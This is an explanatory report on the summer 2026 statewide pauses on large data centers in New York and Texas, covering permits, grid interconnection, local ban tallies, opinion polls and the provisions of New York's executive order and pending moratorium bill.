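# Statewide data center pauses in New York and Texas, summer 2026

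## What a large data center needs from a state, and how local bans spread

In the summer of 2026, the governors of New York and Texas each paused an approval that new data centers need before they can operate. A data center is a building or campus of computer servers with its own power and cooling equipment. The largest, which the industry calls hyperscale, serve cloud computing and artificial intelligence. On July 14, Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, signed Executive Order No. 62 (the Order), a one-year freeze on certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. On August 3, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, sent a letter (the Directive) telling the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator to approve no more data center connections to the grid until they had audited every data center seeking one.

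Towns and counties had by then been stopping projects for more than a year, and press reports in August treated the two governors as latecomers to the same movement. Stan (2026), in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*, described a fight that had spread from zoning meetings to whole states. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide* likewise grouped the two states with the local bans, as prominent examples from either side of the political divide. The grouping is fair politically, but the actions differ considerably in law because a town board, New York's governor and Texas's governor each hold up a different approval.

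### The approvals

A large data center needs permission to use the land, permits for its emissions and the water it draws, and a connection to the grid.

Cities, towns and counties make most land-use decisions. A developer needs a site where local zoning allows a data center, and then a local building permit. Where the zoning code lists data centers as a "by-right" use, officials must approve any project that meets the written standards, and neighbors have little say. Many counties have ended by-right approval. Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia now treat data centers as special or conditional uses, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*, so a developer has to produce site assessments and noise studies and go through public hearings. Warrenton, Virginia, and Big Rapids Township, Michigan, removed data centers from their permitted uses.

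States decide how much power their local governments have. Texas cities have zoning power, but counties typically cannot block development, according to The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news organization. Only 12% of the state's existing data centers are in unincorporated areas, where the county is the only local government, but nearly half of the planned ones would be.

A large data center needs environmental permits from the state. It must have uninterrupted power, so its owner installs backup generators, usually diesel, whose exhaust requires an air permit. Cooling takes water, and a developer who wants to pump it from a river or an aquifer, rather than buy it from a city system, may need a withdrawal permit. Building in or beside a wetland can require another permit, from the state, the US Army Corps of Engineers or both. In New York, the state agency is the Department of Environmental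 Conservation (DEC). The Order covers DEC's discretionary permits, which are those DEC may refuse or put conditions on, and exempts projects whose applications DEC had already deemed complete, according to 6sqft's *New York imposes nation’s first one-year ban on new large data centers* (2026).

A data center also needs a connection to the power grid. Engineers call it a large load, meaning a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own study. The local utility and the grid operator work out whether the existing lines and power plants can carry that demand, and what they would have to build if not. This process is called interconnection, and the list of pending requests is the interconnection queue. A queue can hold far more than developers end up building. In May 2026, the large projects seeking power from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid serving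 most of the state, totaled 439 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record demand. Data centers made up about 89% of those projects, and energy experts doubt that developers will build all of them, according to The Texas Tribune. New York's equivalent figure that month was a little over 12 gigawatts.

| Approval | Who decides in New York | Who decides in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | Cities, towns and villages | Cities; counties have little power to refuse |
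| Environmental permits | DEC | Mainly the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality |
| Grid connection | The local utility and the New York Independent System Operator | The local utility and ERCOT, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) oversees |

A state can stop a project through its environmental agency, as New York did, or through grid connections, as Texas did. Each governor used the power that was more readily available. ERCOT's grid lies inside Texas and a state commission is its main regulator, whereas federal regulators oversee New York's grid operator. A Texas governor therefore has more direct control over connections than most governors do.

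Developers can get around either kind of pause. A developer who builds a private power plant does not need the grid. Stan describes a gas plant in Pecos County, Texas, backed by Amazon and permitted for up to 7.65 gigawatts, that would power one campus without a grid connection. But such a plant needs air permits on a much larger scale than backup generators do, so a freeze like New York's would apply to it.

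### What a megawatt means

Governments sort data centers by the electric power they can draw, measured in megawatts (MW). One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. An average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.2 kilowatts. A data center drawing its full rated power around the clock would use as much electricity as about 17,000 households at 20 MW, 42,000 at 50 MW, 63,000 at 75 MW and 83,000 at 100 MW.

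New York's legislature set a 20 MW threshold in the Responsible Data Center Development Act (the Act), the broader bill it passed in June. The Order's threshold is 50 MW, and ERCOT's first joint study of large loads starts at 75 MW. Many new campuses are well over 100 MW. The Texas Tribune reported that one developer's three proposals in Hood County, Texas, could use as much electricity as 3 million homes, or about 3.6 GW on the assumption above.

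Converting megawatts to homes is rough, because few data centers run at their full rating all the time and household use differs a good deal by state. New York homes use around 600 kilowatt-hours a month and Texas homes nearly twice that, so the Order's 50 MW would match about 61,000 New York homes, while ERCOT's 75 MW would match only about 48,000 Texas homes. The Texas number is much lower on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are running, and grid planners care most about those hours.

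### Counting the local bans

People use "ban" loosely for three kinds of measures. A true ban has no planned end. A moratorium temporarily halts approvals, usually so that officials can write rules. A restriction makes building harder or more expensive without stopping it. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers above 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban. By August, at least 28 cities and counties had passed restrictions through zoning changes and other ordinances, according to a National League of Cities tracker described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

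Most of the local measures are moratoriums. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that officials had mostly designed them as pauses while they drew up development standards, and the law firm Perkins Coie called them regulatory "time-outs" in *The Rack Report* (2026). In practice, local governments stop accepting applications. Edmond, Oklahoma, accepts no rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers, and on November 9 its council voted 5–0 to extend this until June 30, 2027. New York towns were also adopting moratoriums before the governor acted. Lysander, near Syracuse, approved a six-month moratorium on May 7 (Rockefeller Institute of Government, *Updates on the Cloud*, 2026).

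Nobody keeps an official tally, and the unofficial ones disagree by a factor of five. In early August 2026 a reader could have found all of these:

- The technology news site The Information counted more than 500 jurisdictions that banned or restricted new data centers, with over 150 local bans passed in July alone.
- Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, counted more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states, nearly 190 of them since June 1. Stan reports both this total and The Information's.
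- Fadilpasic (2026), in *Why Are So Many US States Trying To Ban Data Centers?*, an article for the technology site BGR, put the number of local jurisdictions with bans at just over 150.
- The law firm McGuireWoods, in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), wrote of more than 100 local governments with outright bans or restrictions.

The Information and Heatmap report similar totals, but one counts places and the other counts laws, and a town like Groton can account for two laws. Both totals include restrictions as well as bans, so neither is strictly a count of bans.

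Definitions alone cannot explain why the counts differ, because McGuireWoods also included restrictions and still arrived at the lowest figure of the four. The age of the counts is a more likely reason. The Information, which worked from legal documents and local news, had only about 300 bans on its list in late June, according to Tom's Hardware, so a total that was six weeks old in August would have missed some 200 places. Fadilpasic gives no source for "over 150". It may be a total from the spring, or it may be The Information's figure for July alone, mistaken for the full total. The Information's numbers also don't quite add up, since 300 plus 150 is less than 500. The wording "more than" accounts for some of the difference, and reporters probably also found older measures they had missed.

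Counts also differ in how they treat measures that have lapsed or have not yet passed. Prince George's County, Maryland, adopted a six-month moratorium in September 2025; a cumulative list still includes it after it expires, while a list of measures in force does not. The US Data Center Moratorium Tracker, which separates these categories, had eight entries in May 2025 and 78 a year later. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reported that only 50 of the 78 were active moratoriums and four were permanent bans, though its headline gave a different number, 69. The rest included proposals and expired measures. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counted 26 measures in California since June, including resolutions, moratoriums and bans, whether passed or proposed.

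As of October 7, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to the latest national total, in ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That is lower than the August totals despite two more months of new measures, presumably because it excludes lighter restrictions. On November 3, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centers, according to Hatfield (2026), in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*. These 38 should not be added to the 500, since some may already have had a moratorium and some of the measures only set limits. By the day after the election, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls, as Greenwood (2026) reported from Ballotpedia's list in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm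 backlash*.

Local bans are increasing, however they are defined. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, found that the vast majority of bans and moratoriums since 2023 dated from 2026, mostly in the Midwest and South. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so 500 is a little over 1% of them, although most of the others have never had a data center proposal to refuse. A local ban applies only within that government's borders. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that developers may respond by moving the project to a neighboring district with weaker rules, and it gives this as a reason for states to step in.

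### What the polls asked

In a survey of 1,000 adults on March 2–18, 2026, Gallup first asked Americans whether they favored or opposed the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence in their local area. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of respondents were opposed, including 48% of all respondents who were strongly opposed, and about a quarter were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed nuclear power plants in a similarly worded question that Gallup has long asked. According to The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026), 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans opposed the data centers. The parties differed more in intensity, with 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed. Gallup asked a separate panel for reasons in April. Half of the opponents mentioned the use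 of water, energy or other resources, and 55% of supporters mentioned jobs.

The Pew Research Center asked a milder question about how comfortable people would be if a new data center started operating in their area. Its sample was ten times larger, at 10,548 adults, and the survey ran from July 20 to August 9, starting after the Order and continuing before and after the Directive. *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that 60% said they would be uncomfortable, including 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, with those who lean toward each party counted as members.

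The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 71% and 60% doesn't show that opposition fell. Gallup measured opposition, while the other survey measured discomfort, and Gallup's question named artificial intelligence. Almost nobody was undecided in Gallup's survey, but other surveys found more uncertainty. In Pew's, 12% of adults had never heard of data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same question twice and found that opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in June and July (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, 2026). Its March figure is 22 points below Gallup's for the same month, so the measured level of opposition depends heavily on who asks and how.

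Trends within one survey are safer evidence, and they all show opinion turning against data centers. Between January and August, the share of Americans who told Pew that data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50% (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). The share who said they are mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%. Among Republicans, that share rose from 24% to 42% (Pogorelec 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). In rural areas, where developers plan most of the new sites, half of residents now think data centers are bad for the environment, up from 32% in January.

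## New York's legislature passes a one-year moratorium bill

New York's bill originally proposed a longer and broader pause. State Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles, both Democrats, introduced it on February 6, 2026 (S9144 in the Senate, A10141 in the Assembly). Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026) described it as a response to construction that had outpaced the state's planning and environmental review. The group, a national environmental organization, had been calling for a nationwide halt since October 2025.

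### The three-year bill

S9144 would have frozen permits for large data centers for at least three years, though people called it a three-year moratorium. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, no state agency or local government could issue a permit to site, build or open a data center able to use 20 MW or more. Before the freeze could end, DEC had to issue environmental rules for the industry, and the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, had to make data centers pay their own energy costs. DEC could not finish its rules sooner than three years after the law took effect, and the freeze would last another 90 days after that. The bill set no end date, so a delay at either agency would have lengthened the moratorium.

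Krueger argued that regulators and legislators needed time to write a comprehensive policy. Without one, she said at a rally in May, hyperscale data centers would raise energy costs, increase fossil fuel use and make noise for miles around, according to Yonkers Times' *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill*.

The demand was new. New York's grid operator had six large-load requests in 2022, totaling about 1 GW, and 48 at the end of 2025, totaling about 12 GW, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, an analysis by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha. Kelles has attributed all 12 GW to data centers. *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, a 2026 New York State Senate press release from Gonzalez, lists 28 large data centers totaling 9,682 MW. That figure is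 probably closer to the data centers' actual share, since factories and other big customers also make large-load requests.

Support for a moratorium grew over the spring. On March 2, more than 100 community, environmental and faith groups endorsed the bill in a letter to Hochul and the legislature, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ New York Groups Call for Passage of Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). By June, the coalition included more than 150 groups, and nearly 500 small business owners had also written in support, according to Food & Water Watch's *Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI/Crypto Data Center Moratorium Passed by Legislature* (2026).

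### One week in June

The state budget ran late in 2026, and legislators had about a week left for everything else. Kelles told constituents in an August newsletter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that legislators had therefore combined language from five data center bills into one. Three of the five were Kelles's, including the moratorium bill. Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, supplied the protections for ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay for the grid through their utility bills. Yudelka Tapia supplied the benefits for host communities, from a bill that the Assembly had passed on May 18, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 9297*. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) instead traces the package to at least four of Gonzalez's bills. Both accounts can be true, because most New York bills have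 a separate sponsor and number in each house.

Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, introduced the combined bill as S10642 late on Monday, June 1. Barrett sponsored the Assembly version, A11560. That afternoon, legislators and environmental advocates had held a press conference at the Capitol to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* reported that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year bill a compromise. Krueger and Kelles signed on as cosponsors.

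Heastie also said that legislators had been discussing the measure with Hochul's office, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026). Hochul had not asked for a statewide pause. The week before, she had called data centers a land-use question for local governments, but said she was looking at a moratorium "intensely". Democrats acknowledged wanting to answer voters' concerns before the November election, though Gonzalez said the issue was bigger than any one election cycle.

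Both houses passed the bill on Thursday, June 4. That was about the earliest possible date, because New York's constitution requires legislators to have a bill's final text for three days before they vote on it, unless the governor waives the wait. The Assembly vote was 102–39. Harris Beach Murtha gives the Senate vote as 44–16, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* and the bill tracker in PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act* give it as 43–17. The two counts differ by one senator's vote. Democrats held 41 of the Senate's 63 seats, so at least two Republicans voted yes on either count. In the Assembly, the bill had one Republican cosponsor, Anil Beephan Jr.

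Assembly Democrats argued that the state had to step in after hearing from local governments and residents, Roy (2026) reported in *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers*. Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* reported that Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a nonprofit fighting a data center in the town of Lansing, said volunteer planning boards should not have to take on billionaires' law firms. The article also covers the opposition. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would signal that New York was closed for business, and the Digital Power Network, which represents bitcoin miners and other operators, made a similar argument to WAMC. The Business Council of New York State objected to the permanent rules more than to the pause, calling them "expansive and unworkable mandates".

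Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, opposed the 12-month freeze because his members would lose construction work, but he did not object to the rest of the bill. Gonzalez replied that data centers create few jobs for the money that goes into them. The news outlet New York Focus had recently reported on a $77 million subsidy for a data center that created one permanent job. Permanent jobs are a separate issue from Nadeau's objection, since his members build the facilities and then move on to the next site.

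### What the compromise gave up

The sponsors gave up two years of the moratorium and also narrowed its scope. S9144 would have frozen both state and local permits, but the Act stops only DEC from issuing permits. Towns can still grant zoning approvals and building permits, and the grid operator can still study connections.

S9144 also tied the end of the freeze to the completion of new rules. The Act's freeze ends after one year even if no rules have been written. DEC has 18 months to finish its impact report, so it could resume issuing permits six months before the report is due, even though the sponsors' main argument was that the state should study the industry before approving more of it. DEC would then only have to recommend new laws and regulations, whereas S9144 ordered it to issue new regulations.

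S9144 called for figures on how data centers affect monthly electricity rates, the interconnection queue and grid reliability, but the Act's list of required subjects for the study omits all three. Kelles told constituents in a newsletter that the report will cover grid reliability and the need for new power plants. DEC can include both because the list is not exhaustive.

In return, the sponsors got permanent obligations in the statute that S9144 had mostly left to agencies or omitted. These may well matter more than a one-year delay to a developer planning a campus that will run for decades. NYPIRG, a student-led advocacy group, welcomed the bill's passage but called it "the very minimum that New Yorkers deserve".

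### What the Act would require

The Act defines a data center as one or more commonly owned facilities at the same site with a peak demand of at least 1 MW. The facilities must also receive electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality, have applied for such service, or have caused a utility some expense. Facilities that public research institutions control and use for research are exempt. A campus with its own power plant and wells, and gas directly from an interstate pipeline, could conceivably fall outside the definition, though few projects could manage without any utility service.

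Different duties start at different sizes. Most of the dates below run from the day the Act becomes law, because it takes effect immediately.

| Part of the Act | Size covered | Who must do what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit freeze | 20 MW and above | DEC issues no new approvals | For one year |
| Local hearing | 20 MW and above | Developer holds a hearing and pays for it | At least three months before any DEC approval |
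| Impact report | All data centers | DEC studies the industry and recommends rules | Within 18 months |
| Separate utility class | 20 MW and above | Utilities propose rates and the Public Service Commission approves them | With each utility's next rate change, and by June 1, 2030 |
| Renewable electricity | 5 MW and above | Operators buy or generate it | One-third from 2030, two-thirds from 2035, 90% from 2040 |
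| Efficiency goals | 1 MW and above | State energy authority sets goals and operators meet them | Goals within one year; existing sites get two years to comply |
| Host-community benefits | New sites of 20 MW and above, and expansions adding that much | Public Service Commission designs a program and owners pay for it | Commission starts within 90 days, with no date for finishing |
| Wages, training and steel | 5 MW and above | Owners and developers meet the standards | At once |

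The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from issuing a large data center any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval". The ban covers minor approvals as well as major ones, but DEC could still renew or modify approvals it had already issued. The Act also exempts large data centers that start construction on or before its effective date, though it doesn't define the start of construction. A developer who had finished an application but not started construction by then would have to wait. Because the exemption depends on the date of signing, each month of delay gives more projects a chance to qualify, at least those that can start construction without a DEC permit.

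**Hearings and the impact report.** Unlike the freeze, the hearing requirement is permanent. Residents must get 30 days' notice, with a detailed account of the project's energy use, water use and public subsidies. Developers have often kept this information from the public, sometimes by having local officials sign non-disclosure agreements. For the statewide report, DEC must work with the state's utility and health departments, the grid operator and the agency that finances water projects. The report must cover subjects that include water consumption, farmland, electronic waste and tax breaks, and give noise levels at intervals from each property line out to half a mile. The public gets at least 120 days to comment on a draft, and DEC must hold hearings in at least five of nine regions.

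**Utility bills.** Electric, gas and water utilities would each have to put large data centers in their own customer class and charge that class the full cost of serving it, including any new infrastructure. The commission could not approve a utility's rate change without such a class. Each year, it would also have to calculate how much large data centers had raised commodity prices, such as the wholesale price of electricity, and charge them for the increase. This second task is much harder because fuel costs and the weather also affect those prices. Regulators could require a deposit, bond or similar guarantee in case a project falls through, but would not have to. Earthjustice highlighted the risk of New Yorkers paying for infrastructure to serve data centers that are never built in *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

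**Energy.** The renewable targets apply to both existing and new data centers, and an independent auditor must verify compliance every year. The Act uses an existing legal definition of renewable power, which includes hydroelectric, wind and solar power but not nuclear. Operators must also generate as much renewable power on site as is feasible, with no phase-in. The energy article contains no penalty of its own for missing a target. Gonzalez's press release gives a 5 MW threshold for the efficiency goals, but the New York State Senate's copy of A11560 applies them to every data center under the Act's definition, which starts at 1 MW.

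**Host communities and labor.** Owners would pay for heat pumps, solar panels and batteries in residents' homes, and for local projects such as broadband, drinking water systems and noise reduction. They would also pay for any measures needed to fully prevent harm to local water supplies. The Public Service Commission would decide the amounts after hearing from residents, and the Long Island Power Authority would run a matching program in its territory. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, the standard rates for public works, unless they had a project agreement with a construction union. They would also have to use American-made iron and steel, and hire apprentices where apprenticeship programs exist.

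### From passage to signature

A bill that has passed both houses in New York can wait for months, because the governor's deadline to act starts only when the legislature delivers it. Governor Hochul's office usually calls for bills in batches, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026), and she has often left the larger or more controversial ones until late in the year. The legislature passed more than 750 bills in its 2026 session, and Hochul signed about 175 of them between June and the start of September.

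Once Hochul receives a bill, her deadline depends on whether the legislature is formally in session. If it is, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, and the bill becomes law if she does not act. After the final adjournment, she has 30 days, and the bill dies if she does not act (a pocket veto). A bill delivered in the last days of December can therefore stay undecided well into January. For example, Hochul vetoed the Grieving Families Act, a 2022 bill on wrongful-death lawsuits, on January 30, 2023.

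The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. The Act passed both houses with slightly more votes than that. But overrides are very rare in New York, and some Democrats who voted for a bill might not vote to override their own governor. The current legislature's term also ends on December 31, so after a late veto the sponsors would have to start again with a new bill in 2027.

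Hochul often takes a middle course between signing and vetoing a bill. She and the legislative leaders agree on changes, she signs the bill as it passed, and the legislature enacts the changes early the next year in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. She handled the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most powerful AI models, this way in December 2025. If she did the same with the data center bill, the freeze would start as soon as she signed it, and an amendment could later raise the threshold or soften the permanent rules.

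### Still undecided in December

Hochul issued the Order on July 14 without acting on the bill. Her office said that she wanted to answer residents' concerns quickly, and that working through the legislation with Senate and Assembly leaders would take time (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). It added that she might still sign the Act. The reference to working through the legislation suggests that she wanted changes. Asked later in the summer about the bills on her list, she said that some had firm deadlines and had to come first, and that her staff "pressure test" each bill and talk to the people it affects. These statements explain why she was taking time, but not what she thinks of the 20 MW threshold or the renewable targets.

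The sponsors replied that the Order was no substitute for the bill. By late July, Democratic legislators and environmental groups were pressing for the bill again (French, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*, 2026). Gonzalez pointed out that the Act would cover data centers of 20 MW or more, while the Order's threshold was 50 MW (*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026). In August, a group of legislators toured potential data center sites around the state to rally support. About 200 people gathered in Lansing, where residents were fighting a local project, to ask Hochul to sign the bill (*Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026).

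Hochul made no decision on the Act before the election. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, had called a moratorium too broad and said communities that supported a data center should be allowed to pursue one. After Hochul won, the climate coalition NY Renews congratulated her in *Gov Hochul* (2026) and asked her to sign the Act before the end of the year.

Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that Gonzalez was at another rally for the bill on December 2, when it was still on its way to the governor's desk. Six months after the bill passed, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it. If she signs in mid-December, DEC's freeze on large data centers would last until mid-December 2027, five months after the Order's one-year pause is due to end. The impact report would follow by June 2028.

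## New York's executive order: what it pauses, for whom and until when

Hochul signed the Order at an event in Brooklyn, where she argued that progress should not bring higher utility bills or noise, according to King's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Two months earlier she had ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" and said she did not want to be inhospitable to a growing industry. Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that the size of the projects waiting for approval helped change her mind.

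The Order's main provisions direct DEC to stop processing certain permits and the Department of Public Service (DPS), the staff agency of the Public Service Commission, to study the industry's effects on the state. The freeze lasts until DPS finishes the study.

### Which permits, and which data centers

DEC must set aside every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a large data center, unless it found the application complete before July 14. The freeze also covers applications that developers file later. DEC leaves these applications undecided rather than rejecting them. The permits may concern air emissions, wetlands, water or stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

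An application is complete, though not yet approved, when it contains everything DEC needs to begin its formal review. New York's Uniform Procedures Act then gives DEC a deadline for its decision. The Order therefore exempts developers who were already entitled to an answer by a certain date. Hochul probably drew the line there because freezing those applications as well would have made DEC miss statutory deadlines.

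According to ISOC LIVE's section-by-section summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, the Order defines a data center as a facility, or a group of facilities on the same site or contiguous sites, that houses computer servers or related equipment for storing, processing, distributing or managing data. Typical features include uninterruptible power supplies and cooling systems for dense computing. The Order covers data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more, so one built for 60 MW is covered even if its developer expects to use only 40 MW.

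The Order exempts facilities whose primary use is manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Universities qualify to the extent that they do academic research, and so does Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that runs a shared research computing center. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes the exemption as covering data centers that "support" these activities, which is too broad, because a cloud data center is not exempt just because its customers are manufacturers.

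A developer might try to avoid the freeze by describing a project as a warehouse or an industrial building. To prevent this, DEC may require any applicant to state in writing whether the application involves a data center, and may refuse to find the application complete without an answer. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) argues that this power considerably extends the Order's reach. DEC can ask whether an application "relates to" a data center, but it holds back only permits for building or expanding one. The freeze probably covers a gas plant on a data center's own site. It is less clear whether it covers a plant that a separate company builds elsewhere if that company sells the power to a data center.

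Here is how the Order would apply to six imaginary projects:

| Project | Frozen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MW data center, application complete before July 14 | No | DEC continues its review |
| The same data center, application incomplete on July 14 | Yes | DEC sets the application aside |
| 45 MW data center | No | It is below the threshold |
| Two 30 MW buildings on adjoining sites | Yes | Together they count as one 60 MW data center |
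| University research computing center of 60 MW | No | Its primary use is research |
| 60 MW data center that needs only local permits | No | The Order leaves local approvals alone |

A project may need several DEC permits, and the Order applies to each application separately, so a complete air permit application would not exempt an incomplete wetlands application. The 45 MW data center would come under the Order if its owner applied to add 10 MW, since the Order covers expansions and the enlarged facility could use 55 MW. A university that leased most of its computing center to a cloud company would have trouble arguing that research was the center's primary use.

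Few data centers of 60 MW could proceed with local permits alone, because their backup generators usually need an air permit. But the Order does not stop ministerial DEC approvals, which DEC must grant to anyone who meets the requirements. Towns can also keep approving site plans and issuing building permits for projects that are waiting for DEC. A developer might use the year to finish the local steps, at the risk of spending money on a project that the state later restricts.

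It is also unclear whether the Order affects permit renewals. Kosek and Lee read it as exempting renewals of permits that DEC has already granted for projects under construction, but they warn that DEC may read it more broadly. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) says the freeze temporarily bars environmental reviews of individual data center projects. That is true of reviews that depend on a frozen DEC application, but a town leading a review for its own zoning decision can presumably continue, since the Order does not bind local governments.

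### The queue and the projects affected

The Order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the state grid operator's queue as of May 2026. More than 8 GW of that arrived in 2025. For comparison, the record peak demand on New York's grid is about 34 GW, set in July 2013.

Hochul has also spoken of 30 pending applications. She was probably counting grid requests rather than applications to DEC, because the number is close to the 28 large data centers on Senator Gonzalez's list in June. Those 28 average about 350 MW each, so most of the demand in the queue is probably from projects far above the thresholds in both the Order and the Act.

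Neither figure shows how much construction the Order has stopped, because the grid operator can keep studying connections during the freeze and a developer may request power long before applying to DEC. The 12 GW is better understood as the most the Order could affect if every project needed a DEC permit and none had a complete application.

Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives $10 billion as the value of halted development in its headline, but the article uses that figure for New York's whole data center pipeline, much of it still in early planning. Some of those projects may be too small for the Order to cover, and others may have had complete applications. But $10 billion is low for a 12 GW pipeline. Developers commonly spend around $10 million per megawatt on a data center before buying any servers, so $10 billion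 would pay for about 1 GW. The estimate must leave out most of the requests in the queue, and it is not a reliable measure of what the Order halted.

The Order itself names no projects. Several proposals are large enough for it to matter:

- TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now develops data centers for artificial intelligence, wants to build on the site of a former coal plant in Lansing. In 2025 it said the site could support up to 400 MW. It was still promoting the project during the freeze and scheduled a public open house for December 1, according to *New York reviews AI data centers* (2026).
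- Niagara Falls Redevelopment has proposed the Niagara Digital Campus, a $1.5 billion project on 53 acres in the city of Niagara Falls. Parlato (2026), in *Niagara Falls Project Answers the Concerns Behind New York's Data Center Moratorium*, presents it as a model of what the state wants, with hydropower from four miles away, its own substation and 550 permanent jobs. The article is an argument for the project, and the Order has no exemption for data centers that use clean power or pay for their own grid equipment.
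- Stream Data Centers proposed a 500 MW campus in 2025 at the STAMP industrial park in Genesee County.

Whether the Order has frozen any of the three projects depends on the project's size, which DEC permits it needs, and whether DEC had found its applications complete before July 14.

The Order also has no exemption for projects already under construction, as DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) points out. A developer who had broken ground but still needed a discretionary permit would have to wait. The Order does not apply to Micron's $100 billion chip factory in Central New York, where Hochul had celebrated the first concrete pour a week earlier, because it is a manufacturing plant.

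### When the freeze ends

The Order has no end date, though people often call it a one-year moratorium. DEC must hold applications until DPS submits a final generic environmental impact statement (GEIS) and a findings statement. A GEIS is a study of a whole class of projects under the State Environmental Quality Review Act, and the findings statement sets out the agency's conclusions from that study.

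The one-year figure comes from Hochul's press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, which describes a pause of "up to one year". Phillips Lytle noticed on the day of the signing that this did not match the Order and warned that the mismatch would create uncertainty for developers. Davis Wright Tremaine also found no deadline for the GEIS in the Order. Kosek and Lee write at one point that DPS must submit the final statement within 12 months, but at another that the trigger is "not a calendar date" and one year is only a target. The second reading fits the Order. The Order does set a 12-month deadline, but for a separate DEC report on water, and the two are easy to confuse.

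The freeze ends when DPS finishes the study, whether that is before or after July 14, 2027. DEC cannot resume sooner on the basis of a press release. If the study is late, Hochul could still keep to the one-year limit she announced by amending or revoking the Order, which she can do at any time without the legislature, but the freeze would then end before the study she said was necessary is complete.

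By December, DPS had published a draft scope, a plan of what the GEIS will cover, and taken comments on it, but it still had to settle the final scope and write a draft GEIS. The state's environmental review rules then require at least 30 days of public comment on the draft, and the Order requires a hearing. The final GEIS follows, and the findings can be issued no sooner than ten days after that. DPS staff also have until February 12, 2027 to propose new rules for connecting large customers. If the GEIS is to examine that proposal, the draft is unlikely to appear much earlier, which would leave a tight but possible schedule of about five months for the remaining steps.

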